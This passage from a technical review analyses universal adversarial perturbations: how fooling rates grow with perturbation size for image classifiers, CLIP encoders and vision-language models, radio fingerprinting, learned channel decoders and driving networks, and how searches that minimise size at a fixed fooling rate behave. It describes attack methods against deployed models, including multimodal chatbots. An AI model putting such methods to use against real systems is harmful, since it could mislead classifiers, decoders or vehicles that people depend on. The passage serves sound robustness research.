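Faster growth explains the shorter running time, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher final fooling rate, because both methods end at the same bound. *Fast-UAP* leaves this question to future work. Aligned pushes may drive more values to plus or minus 10, which would give v a larger L2 norm within the same L-infinity bound.

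*Fast-UAP* omits results for the L2 norm because the patterns produced under that norm often caused noticeable colour shifts in the pictures.

### Searches with few images or none

The original algorithm did badly with small training sets, and newer searches show that this was a weakness of the algorithm. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares several methods. With 500 training images, the original algorithm fooled ResNet-152 on 18 percent of images, while the paper's own method fooled it on 84 percent. On AlexNet, cutting the training set to 500 images lowered the original algorithm's fooling rate from 84 to 49 percent, but the generator's only from 89 to 84 percent.

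Reruns of old methods can make progress look larger than it is. In the same comparison, the original algorithm fooled ResNet-152 on 57 percent of images even with the larger training set, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported 84 to 88.5 percent in 2017.

Data-free methods create perturbations without using photographs. Poursaeed and colleagues describe an early one, which feeds the perturbation alone into the classifier and maximises the product of the average activations in several layers. The assumption is that a pattern that strongly activates the network by itself will also dominate when added to a photograph. This fits the finding of Zhang, Benz and colleagues that the photograph acts like noise to the network next to a targeted universal perturbation.

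*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) takes substitute training images from the unfinished pattern. With an L-infinity bound of 10/255, one of its patterns fooled the network used to make it on 96.3 percent of images and four other networks on 50 to 93 percent. The highest L-infinity rate in the 2017 table was 93.7 percent, and making that pattern required 10,000 photographs.

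### Image–text models

CLIP is a family of models that connect pictures with text. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. To classify a picture, the program compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases that describe the classes. Many chatbots that answer questions about pictures also use a CLIP image encoder.

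Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, searched for one perturbation that works on CLIP encoders the attacker has never seen. They built a pool of 16, 32 or 64 other encoders and repeated these steps:

1. Pick a quarter of the pool.
2. Add v to a batch of ImageNet photographs and measure how similar each perturbed picture's embedding is to that of the clean picture.
3. Change every value of v by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity, then cut back any value beyond 12/255.
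4. Give each chosen encoder a score that is higher if v has fooled it less, so that later rounds favor the resistant encoders and those that earlier rounds have seldom used.

The search needs no labels. It is also well suited to the L-infinity norm, since step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient.

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pool, seven of them vision transformers. Their success rate is the relative loss of performance, (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score, not the fooling rate. If an encoder classifies 70 percent of clean pictures correctly, a success rate of 63.4 percent means its accuracy falls to 25.6 percent. The fooling rate is then at least 44 percent, and it is at most 74 percent if the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The success rate was negative for one older pattern, which slightly improved a model's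 captions.

| Encoders in the pool | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

All four patterns have the same size limit, so a wider search raised the average success rate by 27 points without raising the limit. The best pattern from six earlier methods averaged 51.6 percent. That comparison is less controlled, because Huang and colleagues downloaded the earlier patterns from their creators' repositories and the sizes may not all match.

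The 75.6 percent figure is also a lower limit. Other pools might give a stronger shared pattern, and for each of the nine encoders, the strongest pattern against that encoder alone must be at least as strong as the shared one.

Patterns computed on convolutional encoders, the older type of image network, worked poorly against transformers, while patterns computed on transformers worked against both types. A low transfer rate from a convolutional network to a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the transformer is robust.

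The perturbation also affected four models that write captions and answer questions about pictures, reducing their performance by 4 to 67 percent depending on the model and the task. Two of these models take larger pictures than the pattern was made for, so Huang and colleagues enlarged the pattern by interpolation. For pictures of 448 × 448 pixels, this roughly doubles the pattern's L2 norm but leaves its largest value about the same, so only an L-infinity bound carries over to a new resolution.

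The bound of 12/255 is looser than the older bound of 10/255. A pattern of plus or minus 12 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 4,660 on the 0–255 scale. It has 44 percent more energy than a pattern of plus or minus 10 and more than five times the energy allowed by an L2 bound of 2,000.

Recent studies of image models rarely test L2 bounds. Huang and colleagues tried an L2 version, but they added a penalty of c‖v‖₂ to the objective instead of fixing a bound, and they lowered c from 0.025 for the smallest pool of encoders to 0.015 for the largest. A weaker penalty allows a larger perturbation, so a higher success rate with more encoders could come partly from the perturbation's size, a problem their L-infinity results don't have.

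### Success rates at several sizes

A few studies repeat the search at several L-infinity sizes, which gives some points on the size–fooling curve.

One of the earliest of these experiments is Poursaeed and colleagues' attack on semantic segmentation, a task in which the network labels every pixel of a street scene. They chose a false label map and looked for one perturbation that would make the network output that map for every scene. They measured success as the share of pixels that got the label in the false map.

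| L-infinity bound | Generator | Older iterative method | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

Doubling the bound from 5 to 10 raised the generator's fooling rate by almost 13 points, and doubling the bound again added 5. The advantage of using a separate perturbation for each image shrank from 7.5 points to 1. The two universal searches gave very similar results at every size, which makes it more likely that both are near the limit, though they could share a weakness.

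*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single CLIP model to build targeted perturbations for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The success rate rose from 71.1 percent at a bound of 16/255 to 92.9 percent at 24/255, but only to 96.3 percent at 32/255. These bounds are large, and even the smallest is 1.6 times the usual ImageNet bound.

*LAMP* (2026) attacked models that take several pictures in one prompt. The success rate rose strongly with the size of the perturbation up to 12/255 and changed little beyond that. At every size, perturbing two of the pictures worked much better than perturbing one. The attacker's budget therefore includes the number of perturbed pictures, which a bound on each perturbation does not limit.

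These curves flatten at sizes between about 10/255 and 24/255, but they come from different tasks. None shows where an L2 curve would flatten.

### Energy ratios in decibels

For a picture, the L2 norm is mainly a convenience. For a radio signal, the squared L2 norm is the signal's energy, up to a constant, and the bound corresponds to a limit on transmitted energy. Engineers usually state such limits as ratios in decibels (dB):

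ratio in dB = 10 · log₁₀(‖v‖₂² / ‖x‖₂²) = 20 · log₁₀(‖v‖₂ / ‖x‖₂)

Each −10 dB step divides the energy by 10 and the norm by about 3.2. At −20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the signal's energy and one tenth of its norm. At −30 dB, it has one thousandth of its energy and about 3.2 percent of its norm.

The image bounds convert to decibels in the same way. For an average ImageNet picture, which has an L2 norm of about 50,000, the L2 bound of 2,000 is −28 dB. A pattern of ±10 everywhere is −22 dB, and one of ±12 is −21 dB.

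### Radio fingerprinting

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small signal distortions caused by imperfections in its hardware. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* tested universal perturbations on networks that distinguish between ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard. It sets the perturbation's size by the perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels. Its success rate is the network's error rate, the share of signals attributed to a device other than the true one.

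When the attacker knew the network, a perturbation at −40 dB caused errors on about 80 percent of packets for an LSTM and 60 percent for a GRU, two types of network that process a signal in sequence. Perturbations computed separately for each packet reached nearly 100 percent on both at the same ratio. Causing errors on 84 percent of packets for the convolutional network took a perturbation at about −16 dB, which has 250 times as much energy as one at −40 dB.

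The success rate levelled off at 90 percent as the energy increased. At high energy, the network assigned every packet to the same device, so packets that came from that device were still classified correctly. With ten equally common devices, those packets make up 10 percent of the total, which leaves the 90 percent ceiling that the linear theory predicts.

In the most realistic test, the attacker had different devices and a different type of network, and could add the perturbation only after using the first two of a packet's eight opening signals to synchronise. At −18 dB, the attack still caused errors on 81.7 percent of packets for the convolutional network, while noise of the same energy caused almost none.

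But the researchers added the perturbation to the classifier's input instead of transmitting it. That input is a spectrogram (a picture of the signal's frequencies over time), which the receiver computes after several stages of processing. The ratio of −18 dB applies to the spectrogram and does not directly show how much power an attacker would have to transmit.

### Learned channel decoders

A channel decoder recovers a message from a noisy transmission, using redundant bits that the sender added according to an error-correcting code. The sender transmits each bit as +1 or −1, and the channel adds random noise. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attacked two transformer-based decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, and compared them with two classical algorithms. They counted a codeword (one encoded block of bits)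 as an error if the decoder got any bit wrong.

The table gives the average number of codewords per error for a 121-bit code, so a higher number means fewer errors. The signal-to-noise ratio per message bit was 6 dB. Lei and colleagues computed the perturbations on ECCT and reused them on the other decoders.

| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbation for each signal |
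|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The universal perturbation made ECCT fail about 14 times as often, and it transferred well to CrossMPT but poorly to the classical decoders. This doesn't prove that the classical decoders are robust, because none of these perturbations was designed for them. The effect depends on how noisy the channel is. At 4 dB, ECCT failed on one in 8.6 codewords without an attack and one in 5.1 with the universal perturbation.

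The size of these perturbations is uncertain because Lei and colleagues give two inconsistent figures. Their formula is ‖v‖₂ ≤ α‖y‖₂, where y is the received signal and α is 0.001, which limits the perturbation to one millionth of the signal's energy (−60 dB). In the text, they put the energy at one thousandth of the signal's (−30 dB), which allows a norm about 32 times as large.

The results rule out −60 dB. When the channel noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a fixed shift v can raise a decoder's error rate from p to at most

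Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖v‖₂/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any decoder. For ECCT in the table, p is 1/11,000, σ is about 0.50 and ‖y‖₂ is about 12.3. At −60 dB, the error rate could rise only to about one in 10,000. At −30 dB it could rise to one in 670, which leaves room for the measured one in 800. Another table in the paper gives one in 200 for what seems to be the same test, and that would take about −26 dB.

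The result for random noise supports the same conclusion. At −30 dB, this noise would add only about 0.5 percent to the noise energy already in the channel, which should hardly matter, yet ECCT failed three times as often. The comparisons between attacks at equal norm may still hold, but the claim that such tiny perturbations are enough to cause failures needs checking.

Lei and colleagues tried two searches for the universal perturbation. The first follows the gradient of the average loss. The second computes the gradient η for each sample signal (now without scaling it to length 1), averages the matrices ηηᵀ and takes the leading eigenvector of the average, much as in the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues. On a shorter, 64-bit code, again with the same bound, the first search made ECCT fail on one in 360 codewords and the second on one in 150.

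They also varied α from 0.0001 to 0.1. The decoders failed more often as α grew, especially on the cleaner channels.

### When the output is a number

Some networks output a number instead of a label, such as a steering angle. Almost any perturbation changes that number slightly, so the share of changed outputs would be close to 100 percent and would say nothing. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, replaced the fooling rate with two measures for networks that drive a car from camera images:

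- the mean error, which is the average change in the output, counted as negative when it goes the wrong way for the attacker
- the success rate, which is the share of video frames on which the output moves in the attacker's direction by more than a threshold T

The second measure is a fooling rate with an extra setting. The table lists this rate for three driving networks when the attacker wanted the car to steer right.

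| Threshold T | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5° | 96.3% | 90.5% | 33.5% |
| 14° | 89.5% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| 21° | 76.5% | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| 28° | 45.4% | 45.1% | 5.3% |

For CILRS, the same perturbations succeed on 96 percent or 45 percent of frames, depending only on the threshold T. A success rate for a numerical output therefore means little without its threshold, and each T has its own size–fooling curve.

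Zhang and colleagues limited the change in any pixel value to 2 out of 255 in the simulated videos, which they used for CILRS and CILR, and to 5 in the real videos, which they used for MotionTransformer. MotionTransformer was harder to mislead despite the larger limit. It also receives a second input that tracks motion between frames, and the attack left that input unchanged.

The search method also affected the results here. Each perturbation had to change both steering and speed. With equal weight on the two goals, the mean steering error on CILRS was 22.2°. Adjusting the weights during the search raised this to 29.2°, while the speed error stayed at about 22 km/h. A simple one-step attack that computed a new perturbation for every frame produced a steering error of only 1.0°, although it could have at least matched the universal perturbation by reusing it on every frame.

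These perturbations are universal in a narrower sense than the ones for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 14 short videos (15 to 66 frames) and measured its effect on the same frames. The success rates therefore don't show how well one pattern would work on a new road. The videos were also recorded in advance, so a wrong steering angle in one frame didn't change the next one.

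## Experiments that fix the fooling rate and minimise the size

An attacker who needs a classifier to fail on 95 percent of images wants to know how small the perturbation can be. Finding out means reversing the search:

minimise ‖v‖ₚ while keeping the fooling rate close to 1 − δ

A search for the smallest perturbation gives only an upper bound on the minimum size, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out for single images. The search is harder for universal perturbations because it has to maintain the chosen fooling rate over thousands of images instead of changing one label.

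The original algorithm doesn't minimise the perturbation's size for a fixed fooling rate, because it uses the target rate only to decide when to stop. An experimenter could find the size that gives a 95 percent fooling rate by running a fixed-size search at many sizes, but each size tried would require a complete search.

### Switching between two losses

Şen, Karlı and Temizel (2022), in *Training Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Alternating Loss Functions*, a five-page workshop paper, proposed doing it in one run. Şen's thesis, from later the same year, gives the full account. The idea comes from an attack on single images that works on fooling the network until it succeeds and then works on making the change less visible. For a universal perturbation, each step goes as follows:

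1. Add v to a batch of training images and run the network on them.
2. Estimate the current fooling rate.
3. If the rate is below the target, choose the attack loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to a chosen target class. Otherwise choose the norm loss, ‖v‖ₚ.
4. Change v slightly to lower the chosen loss.

The three versions of the method estimate the rate in step 2 differently. The batch version uses only the current batch. The epoch-batch version uses only the attack loss until an epoch (one pass through the training images) ends with the rate at or above the target. It then follows the batch rule, but returns to using only the attack loss if a later epoch ends below the target. The running-total version estimates the rate from all the images processed so far in the current epoch.

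The batch version tends to settle below the target fooling rate. With 32 images in a batch and a target of 95 percent, v has to fool at least 31 of them to trigger a norm step. If v fools 93 percent of all images, about a third of batches still pass this test by chance, so v keeps shrinking on those steps even though it is already too weak. The rate settles where norm steps lower it as much as attack steps raise it. This happens at 93 percent if one norm step lowers the rate about as much as two attack steps raise it.

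Şen attributes part of the difficulty to scale, since the norm loss stays around 10 under L2 while the attack loss falls to about 0.1. But the size of a step depends on the gradient of each loss, not its value. The gradient of the L2 norm has length 1 however large the norm is, while the gradient of the attack loss shrinks once the network puts most images in the target class. The imbalance is therefore probably real, but the factor of 100 between the losses is not a good measure of it.

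The epoch-batch version tends to overshoot the target rate. An epoch of 10,000 images contains 313 batches, and in attack mode all 313 steps strengthen v. Under the batch rule, the rate then falls below the target again, which triggers another epoch of pure attack. The final rate depends on where in this cycle training ends.

The running total smooths out random variation between batches. After a shortfall, the attack loss stays on until later batches have made up for it. This version doesn't work with a target of 100 percent, because a single image that keeps its label holds the total below 100 percent for the rest of the epoch. Every remaining step is then an attack step, and v keeps growing.

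### Results under the L2 norm

Şen set the target fooling rate at 95 percent and chose "peacock" as the target class. The training set had 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and the test set was the usual 50,000 validation images. Each run lasted 20 epochs. Strong perturbations tend to push the fooling rate to 100 percent, so a target of 95 percent is a good test of whether the method can control the rate.

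The comparison included the original algorithm and Feature-UAP (F-UAP), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 and which trains v by gradient steps at a fixed size. Both used a size bound equal to the norm that the running-total version had reached. The table gives norms, with fooling rates in brackets, followed by the fooling rates of these two methods at the matched size.

| Network | Batch | Epoch-batch | Running total | F-UAP | Original algorithm |
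|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 9.14 (93%) | 14.11 (98%) | 11.16 (95%) | 90% | 33% |
| ResNet50 | 9.08 (93%) | 14.36 (98%) | 11.66 (95%) | 93% | 34% |
| GoogLeNet | 9.56 (91%) | 15.73 (98%) | 13.01 (95%) | 91% | 43% |
| VGG16 | 7.10 (95%) | 7.39 (95%) | 5.52 (95%) | 70% | 30% |
| ViT | 10.44 (91%) | 17.63 (98%) | 11.84 (95%) | 50% | 50% |

The running-total version kept the fooling rate at 95 percent on all five networks, with perturbation norms of 5.5 to 13.0. On VGG16, the batch version alone was enough to hold that target, so the epoch-batch version did not need to return to pure attack. This would explain why it didn't overshoot there.

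F-UAP had a lower fooling rate at the same size on every network, by only 2 points on ResNet50 but by 45 on ViT. Its patterns on VGG16 and ViT were clearly much weaker than the strongest the bound allowed.

The results that missed the target fooling rate give extra points on the size–fooling curve. On the four networks other than VGG16, perturbations with a 98 percent fooling rate had norms 54 to 69 percent larger than those with a rate of 91–93 percent. Over the same range, the bound for flat decision boundaries would grow by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5, and the first term of the bound for curved boundaries by about 20 percent. The measured growth is between the two and much closer to the curved case. The comparison is loose because the points come from different algorithms and each norm is only an upper bound on the size needed.

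### Results under the L-infinity norm

| Network | Batch | Epoch-batch | Running total | F-UAP | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.17 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.11 (96%) | 99% | 52% |
| ResNet50 | 0.17 (100%) | 0.18 (100%) | 0.13 (96%) | 99% | 60% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.20 (100%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.16 (96%) | 99% | 79% |
| VGG16 | 0.16 (100%) | 0.17 (100%) | 0.11 (95%) | 99% | 75% |
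| ViT | 0.27 (100%) | 0.28 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

The batch and epoch-batch versions reached a fooling rate of 100 percent on every network. The running-total version stayed within one percentage point of the target on the four convolutional networks but reached 100 percent on ViT.

Şen's explanation is that a tiny change in the L-infinity norm can change the whole pattern a great deal. If every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture moves by another 0.01, the summed change rises by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505 (the thesis prints 1,491.87). But a pattern of plus or minus 0.11 everywhere already has a summed change of about 16,558, so the extra 0.01 makes it 9 percent larger. A 9 percent increase under L2 would have the same effect on such a pattern.

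A more likely cause is the gradient of the norm loss. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest value in v, so its gradient is zero for all the others. A norm step directly lowers one value, or a few tied ones, while an attack step can change all 150,528. A whole run has only about 6,260 steps, too few to lower every value one at a time. The optimiser, Adam, also normally carries momentum from earlier steps, so the other values can keep moving in the attack's direction during a norm step.

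This would also explain why the running total does better. At a true rate of 99 percent, about 4 percent of batches contain two or more images that v fails to fool. Under the batch rule, each such batch triggers an attack step, which can undo a long series of norm steps. With the running total, isolated batches like these don't trigger an attack step, so the norm steps continue until the average falls.

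F-UAP now has the higher fooling rate on the convolutional networks, at 99 percent against 95 or 96. A search with a fixed L-infinity bound can push every value to its limit, which is best according to the linear theory, whereas reducing the largest values does nothing to push the others to the limit. The running-total sizes are therefore probably well above the smallest L-infinity sizes that reach 95 percent.

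### Pixel scale and the meaning of "fooling rate"

The thesis never states the pixel scale, but the norms fit values between 0 and 1 best. If so, the running-total L2 norms correspond to about 1,400 to 3,300 on the 0–255 scale, close to the usual bound of 2,000. The L-infinity norms correspond to 28 to 48, three to five times the usual bound of 10.

The original algorithm scored only 43 percent on GoogLeNet at an L2 norm of 13.01, or about 3,300, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 82 percent at 2,000. A poor rerun of the algorithm seems a better explanation than norms measured on normalised inputs. If the inputs were normalised, 13.01 would mean only about 750, and the low score would be less surprising. But the running-total version would also have reached 95 percent on VGG16 at a norm of about 320, less than a sixth of the usual bound, which is hard to believe.

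The fooling rate in the thesis is almost certainly the error rate against the true label. The thesis's definitions conflict, but one set of failed runs supports the pseudocode, which counts incorrect predictions. With a Gaussian mask over the pattern, the reported fooling rates were 30 percent on GoogLeNet, 22 percent on ResNet50 and 23 to 24 percent on ViT, and barely varied between algorithms or norms. The clean accuracies listed by Wang and colleagues imply error rates of 30.2, 23.9 and 18.9 percent for GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with no perturbation. A pattern with almost no effect would have a fooling rate close to zero if the measure counted changed labels, and about 0.1 percent if it counted images classified as peacocks.

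An error rate of 95 percent leaves 5 percent of images with the right label. For GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and ViT, that means about 93 or 94 percent of the images they had classified correctly now get a wrong label. The mix-up therefore makes little difference to how strong these patterns look, but it leaves unclear how many images were classified as peacocks.

### Masks that keep the pattern near the edges

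Şen noticed that the recognisable features in these patterns gathered near the edges of the image, while the centre held faint, shapeless noise. After some training, gradients were also larger away from the centre. Şen guesses that features of the target class are easier to add around the object in a photograph, which usually occupies the centre. Removing the noise in the middle might then reduce the perturbation's size without weakening it much.

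The method multiplies v by a mask after every step. Şen tried four shapes:

- A circular mask sets everything within a radius of 100, 112 or 124 pixels of the centre to zero. At 112 pixels, this removes 79 percent of the picture.
- A rectangular mask keeps only a frame 10, 20 or 30 pixels wide. The 30-pixel frame removes 54 percent of the picture.
- A Gaussian mask rises gradually from the centre outwards.
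- A Butterworth mask also rises smoothly, but over a much narrower band.

The table gives the L2 norms of the running-total version at a 95 percent fooling rate. The thesis reports two runs of the unmasked attack, one for the main comparison and one for the masks, and their results differ.

| Network | Unmasked, main comparison | Unmasked, mask comparison | Circular, 112 pixels | Rectangular, 30 pixels |
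|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 11.16 | 9.93 | 7.73 | 8.61 |
| ResNet50 | 11.66 | 10.30 | 7.76 | 8.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 13.01 | 10.11 | 12.53 | 8.10 |
| VGG16 | 5.52 | 7.19 | 6.81 | 7.07 |
| ViT | 11.84 | 11.84 | 10.63 | 12.68 |

In the mask comparison, the circular and rectangular masks each lowered the norm on four of the five networks. But the norm for the same unmasked attack varied by up to 30 percent between the two runs, which is as large as most of the reductions. On DenseNet121 and ResNet50, both masks gave smaller norms than either unmasked run, so the reduction there appears real. On VGG16, an unmasked run gave the smallest norm. The thesis also reports only the best of three settings for each mask, which gives the masks extra chances to produce a small norm.

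A mask can never lower the true minimum, because an unmasked search can also leave the centre blank. Masks are best understood as help for an imperfect search. The masked runs found smaller patterns at the same fooling rate, so the unmasked search must have missed them, and its norms were not the smallest possible.

The Gaussian mask failed completely, with L2 norms of about 3 and errors near the clean rate. Şen blames fractional weights for fading the features. Repetition makes the fading much worse, since a value under a weight of 0.7 keeps only 3 percent of its size after ten steps unless new steps rebuild it. A mask of zeros and ones has no such effect. The Butterworth mask has fractional weights only in a narrow ring. It mostly kept the target rate, but at higher norms than no mask. (Taken literally, the thesis's formula for the Gaussian mask lowers no weight by more than 0.00002, so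 the program presumably rescales it.)

No mask lowered the L-infinity norm. With the running total, the norm was 0.12 to 0.19 without a mask, 0.13 to 0.23 with the circular mask, and 0.23 to 0.51 with the Butterworth mask. The rectangular mask matched the unmasked norm on VGG16 and raised it elsewhere. The linear theory predicts this, because blanking small values in the centre doesn't lower the largest value, and the remaining values must compensate for the missing ones. In this second set of runs, the unmasked attack on ViT scored 96 percent instead of 100, so the earlier loss of control there may have been partly chance.

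### A norm penalty in a generator

Instead of switching between two losses, a search can add them. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a generator to turn random numbers into universal perturbations, with the loss

attack term + α · ‖v‖ₚ

The attack term compares the log-probability of the original class with that of the most probable other class. It stops falling once the other class becomes more probable, so after that only the norm term can lower the loss for that image. The weight α was 4.0 in every experiment.

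The generator also had a cap on size, equivalent to the usual 2,000 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. Training began at a small fraction of the cap, such as a tenth, and allowed a larger pattern whenever progress stalled. On three ImageNet networks, the patterns gave error rates of 77 to 91 percent under L2 and 77 to 88 percent under L-infinity. Hayes and Danezis say their method consistently outperforms earlier ones, but their table supports this only for L-infinity, where it beat the original algorithm by 0.2 to 3.3 points on ImageNet. Under L2, the original algorithm did slightly better on two of the three networks.

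They also compare their 84.6 percent error rate on VGG-19 with the 80.1 percent fooling rate of Poursaeed and colleagues, whose similar generator has no norm penalty. Because these are different measures and VGG-19 mislabels 29 percent of clean images, the comparison doesn't show that the penalty helped. The results also don't show whether the patterns ended up below the cap, or by how much.

Using α = 4.0 for both norms is odd, because it makes the size term dominant under L2 and almost irrelevant under L-infinity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern at the L2 cap adds about 31 to the loss, and a pattern at the L-infinity cap adds about 0.16. By comparison, the attack term is about 7 when the original class is a thousand times as probable as its rival.

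### How a penalty weight selects a point on the curve

Suppose a search maximises the fooling rate minus λ times the size, F(ξ) − λξ. At the maximum, the slope of the size–fooling curve equals λ. The choice of λ therefore sets the trade-off between size and fooling rate, but the experimenter learns both values only after the search.

Some points are out of reach for every weight. Take an S-shaped curve, F(ξ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ − 10)/1.5)), which passes 50 percent at a size of 10:

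| Weight λ | Best size | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 98.5% |
| 0.03 | 14.5 | 95.3% |
| 0.06 | 13.3 | 90.0% |
| 0.07 | 0 | about 0% |

Just below a weight of 0.07, the best answer jumps from a pattern that fools about 88 percent of images to no pattern, so no weight gives a fooling rate of 50 or 70 percent. Real curves can have this shape. When Hayes and Danezis plotted the success of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 against their size, they got S-curves for all three networks. They explain the slow start and finish by the spread in the networks' confidence, since the attack succeeds on a few images with a tiny change and on a few others only with a much larger one.

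The unit of size also matters. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) minimises the loudness of a perturbation in decibels plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. Because decibels are logarithmic, a 10 percent cut in amplitude lowers the level by about 0.9 decibels at any volume, so a cut of fixed absolute size lowers it more when the sound is quieter. Exact minimisation would lead to silence, because the decibel level can fall without limit while the penalty for failure stays finite. A gradient search can still give useful results by stopping at a local minimum before it reaches silence.

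Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue in general against using fixed weights when one of the quantities has to meet a requirement. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for a class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50 and 54 percent, and the 6 largest gave 75 or more. They concede that a finer sweep might find a weight that works.

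Their alternative is an adaptive weight, which grows while the requirement is unmet and shrinks when it is exceeded. This rule hit the target in 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adaptation. Şen's method is similar but cruder, since it gives all the weight to one loss or the other, though its running total provides some of the memory that an adaptive weight has. Adaptive weights can oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues needed extra damping to make them settle on a non-convex curve.

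*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive weights to universal perturbations for tabular data, such as loan applications and sensor readings from water plants. The search minimises the squared L2 norm of v and requires v to fool the classifier on every training example. Each example has its own weights, one of which increases only while v fails to fool the classifier on that example. The perturbed data must also obey rules such as fixed relations between sensors.

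The method fell far short of that 100 percent target within the L2 size of 0.4 used for the comparison. Its success rate on new examples ranged from 2.9 percent for loans to 75.4 percent for traffic from medical devices. It still beat the original algorithm, which scored zero on four of the five datasets, partly because the original ignores the rules that the perturbed data must obey. Although the problem is formulated as minimising the size at a fixed fooling rate, the reported results are fooling rates at a fixed size. The search also returns the vector with the highest success rate found, not the smallest one that meets a target.

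### Evolutionary search with a shrinking bound

The genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses a penalty that applies only above a size limit. It keeps a population of 50 candidate patterns, combines and randomly alters them, and favors those with the highest

share of images misclassified − λ · max(0, ‖v‖₂ − ξ)

The limit ξ falls by the same percentage each generation, from 85 to 35 over 64 generations, so it is about 55 halfway through. A separate operation sets randomly chosen pixel values to zero and stops once the patterns are within the limit.

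Genetic algorithms usually carry the best candidate to the next generation unchanged. Here that rule kept the search stuck on a large random pattern from the first generation, because the operations that shrink its offspring were never applied to the pattern itself. Wang and colleagues dropped the rule, so every candidate has to qualify again under the tighter limit.

In the illustrated run, the L2 norm fell from about 110 to about 40, while the share of misclassified images rose from 51.6 to 54.7 percent. With 64 images in a batch, that is 33 images at the start and 35 at the end, on different batches, so the increase is well within chance. The search started from a random pattern that was already as damaging as the final one, and it cut the energy by almost 90 percent at a roughly constant error rate. In practice, it solved the reversed problem, although its score fixes neither the norm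 nor the error rate.

The final norm of 40 is above the final limit of 35. A soft penalty allows this when the gain from misclassifying more images outweighs the λ-weighted penalty for the extra size. The search may also have run out of generations. Wang and colleagues don't report λ, so we can't tell from the result which explanation is correct.

These norms must be for normalised inputs, not pixels on the 0–1 scale. They report a mean squared error below 50 on the 0–255 scale, which limits the L2 norm to about 2,740 on that scale. A norm of 40 converts to about 2,300 if the inputs are normalised, but to 10,200 if they are on the 0–1 scale, which is well over the limit. At about 2,300, the final pattern is slightly larger than the usual L2 bound.

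At that size it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 40.6 percent, whereas an earlier evolutionary attack lowered it to 44.6 percent with a mean squared error of 394 after 1,408 generations. This is a large improvement for a search without gradients, but gradient-based searches do much better. The pattern's fooling rate on GoogLeNet can't be much above 59 percent, while the original algorithm reached 82 percent in 2017 at a norm of 2,000.

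## Studies of how visible the perturbations are

Papers on universal perturbations usually call their patterns "quasi-imperceptible" and normally support this with a few example images. This evidence is weak because the researchers who made the pattern choose the examples, print them small and judge them by eye. Researchers also disagree about which patterns are visible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose an L-infinity bound of 10 because patterns of that size looked almost invisible to them, but *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) calls a pattern with the same bound perceivable.

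Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason. (Ayon Sen is not the Şen of the alternating-loss thesis.)

### Why equal norms can look different

A norm depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes, not on where they are, how their signs are arranged or which image they are added to.

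People notice noise more easily on a clear sky than on gravel, where the existing contrast hides it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that uses this effect to hide watermarks, adds that the eye is more sensitive to changes in red and green than in blue.

How visible a perturbation is also depends on how fine its pattern is. Deng and Karam use a 1992 model to estimate the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can see, for each of 64 wave patterns in a block of 8 × 8 pixels. For someone sitting 60 cm from a screen with 80 pixels per inch, the finest wave becomes visible only at 11 times the L2 norm at which the most visible wave does. Zooming in makes every wave coarser, so a pattern invisible on one screen may be obvious on another.

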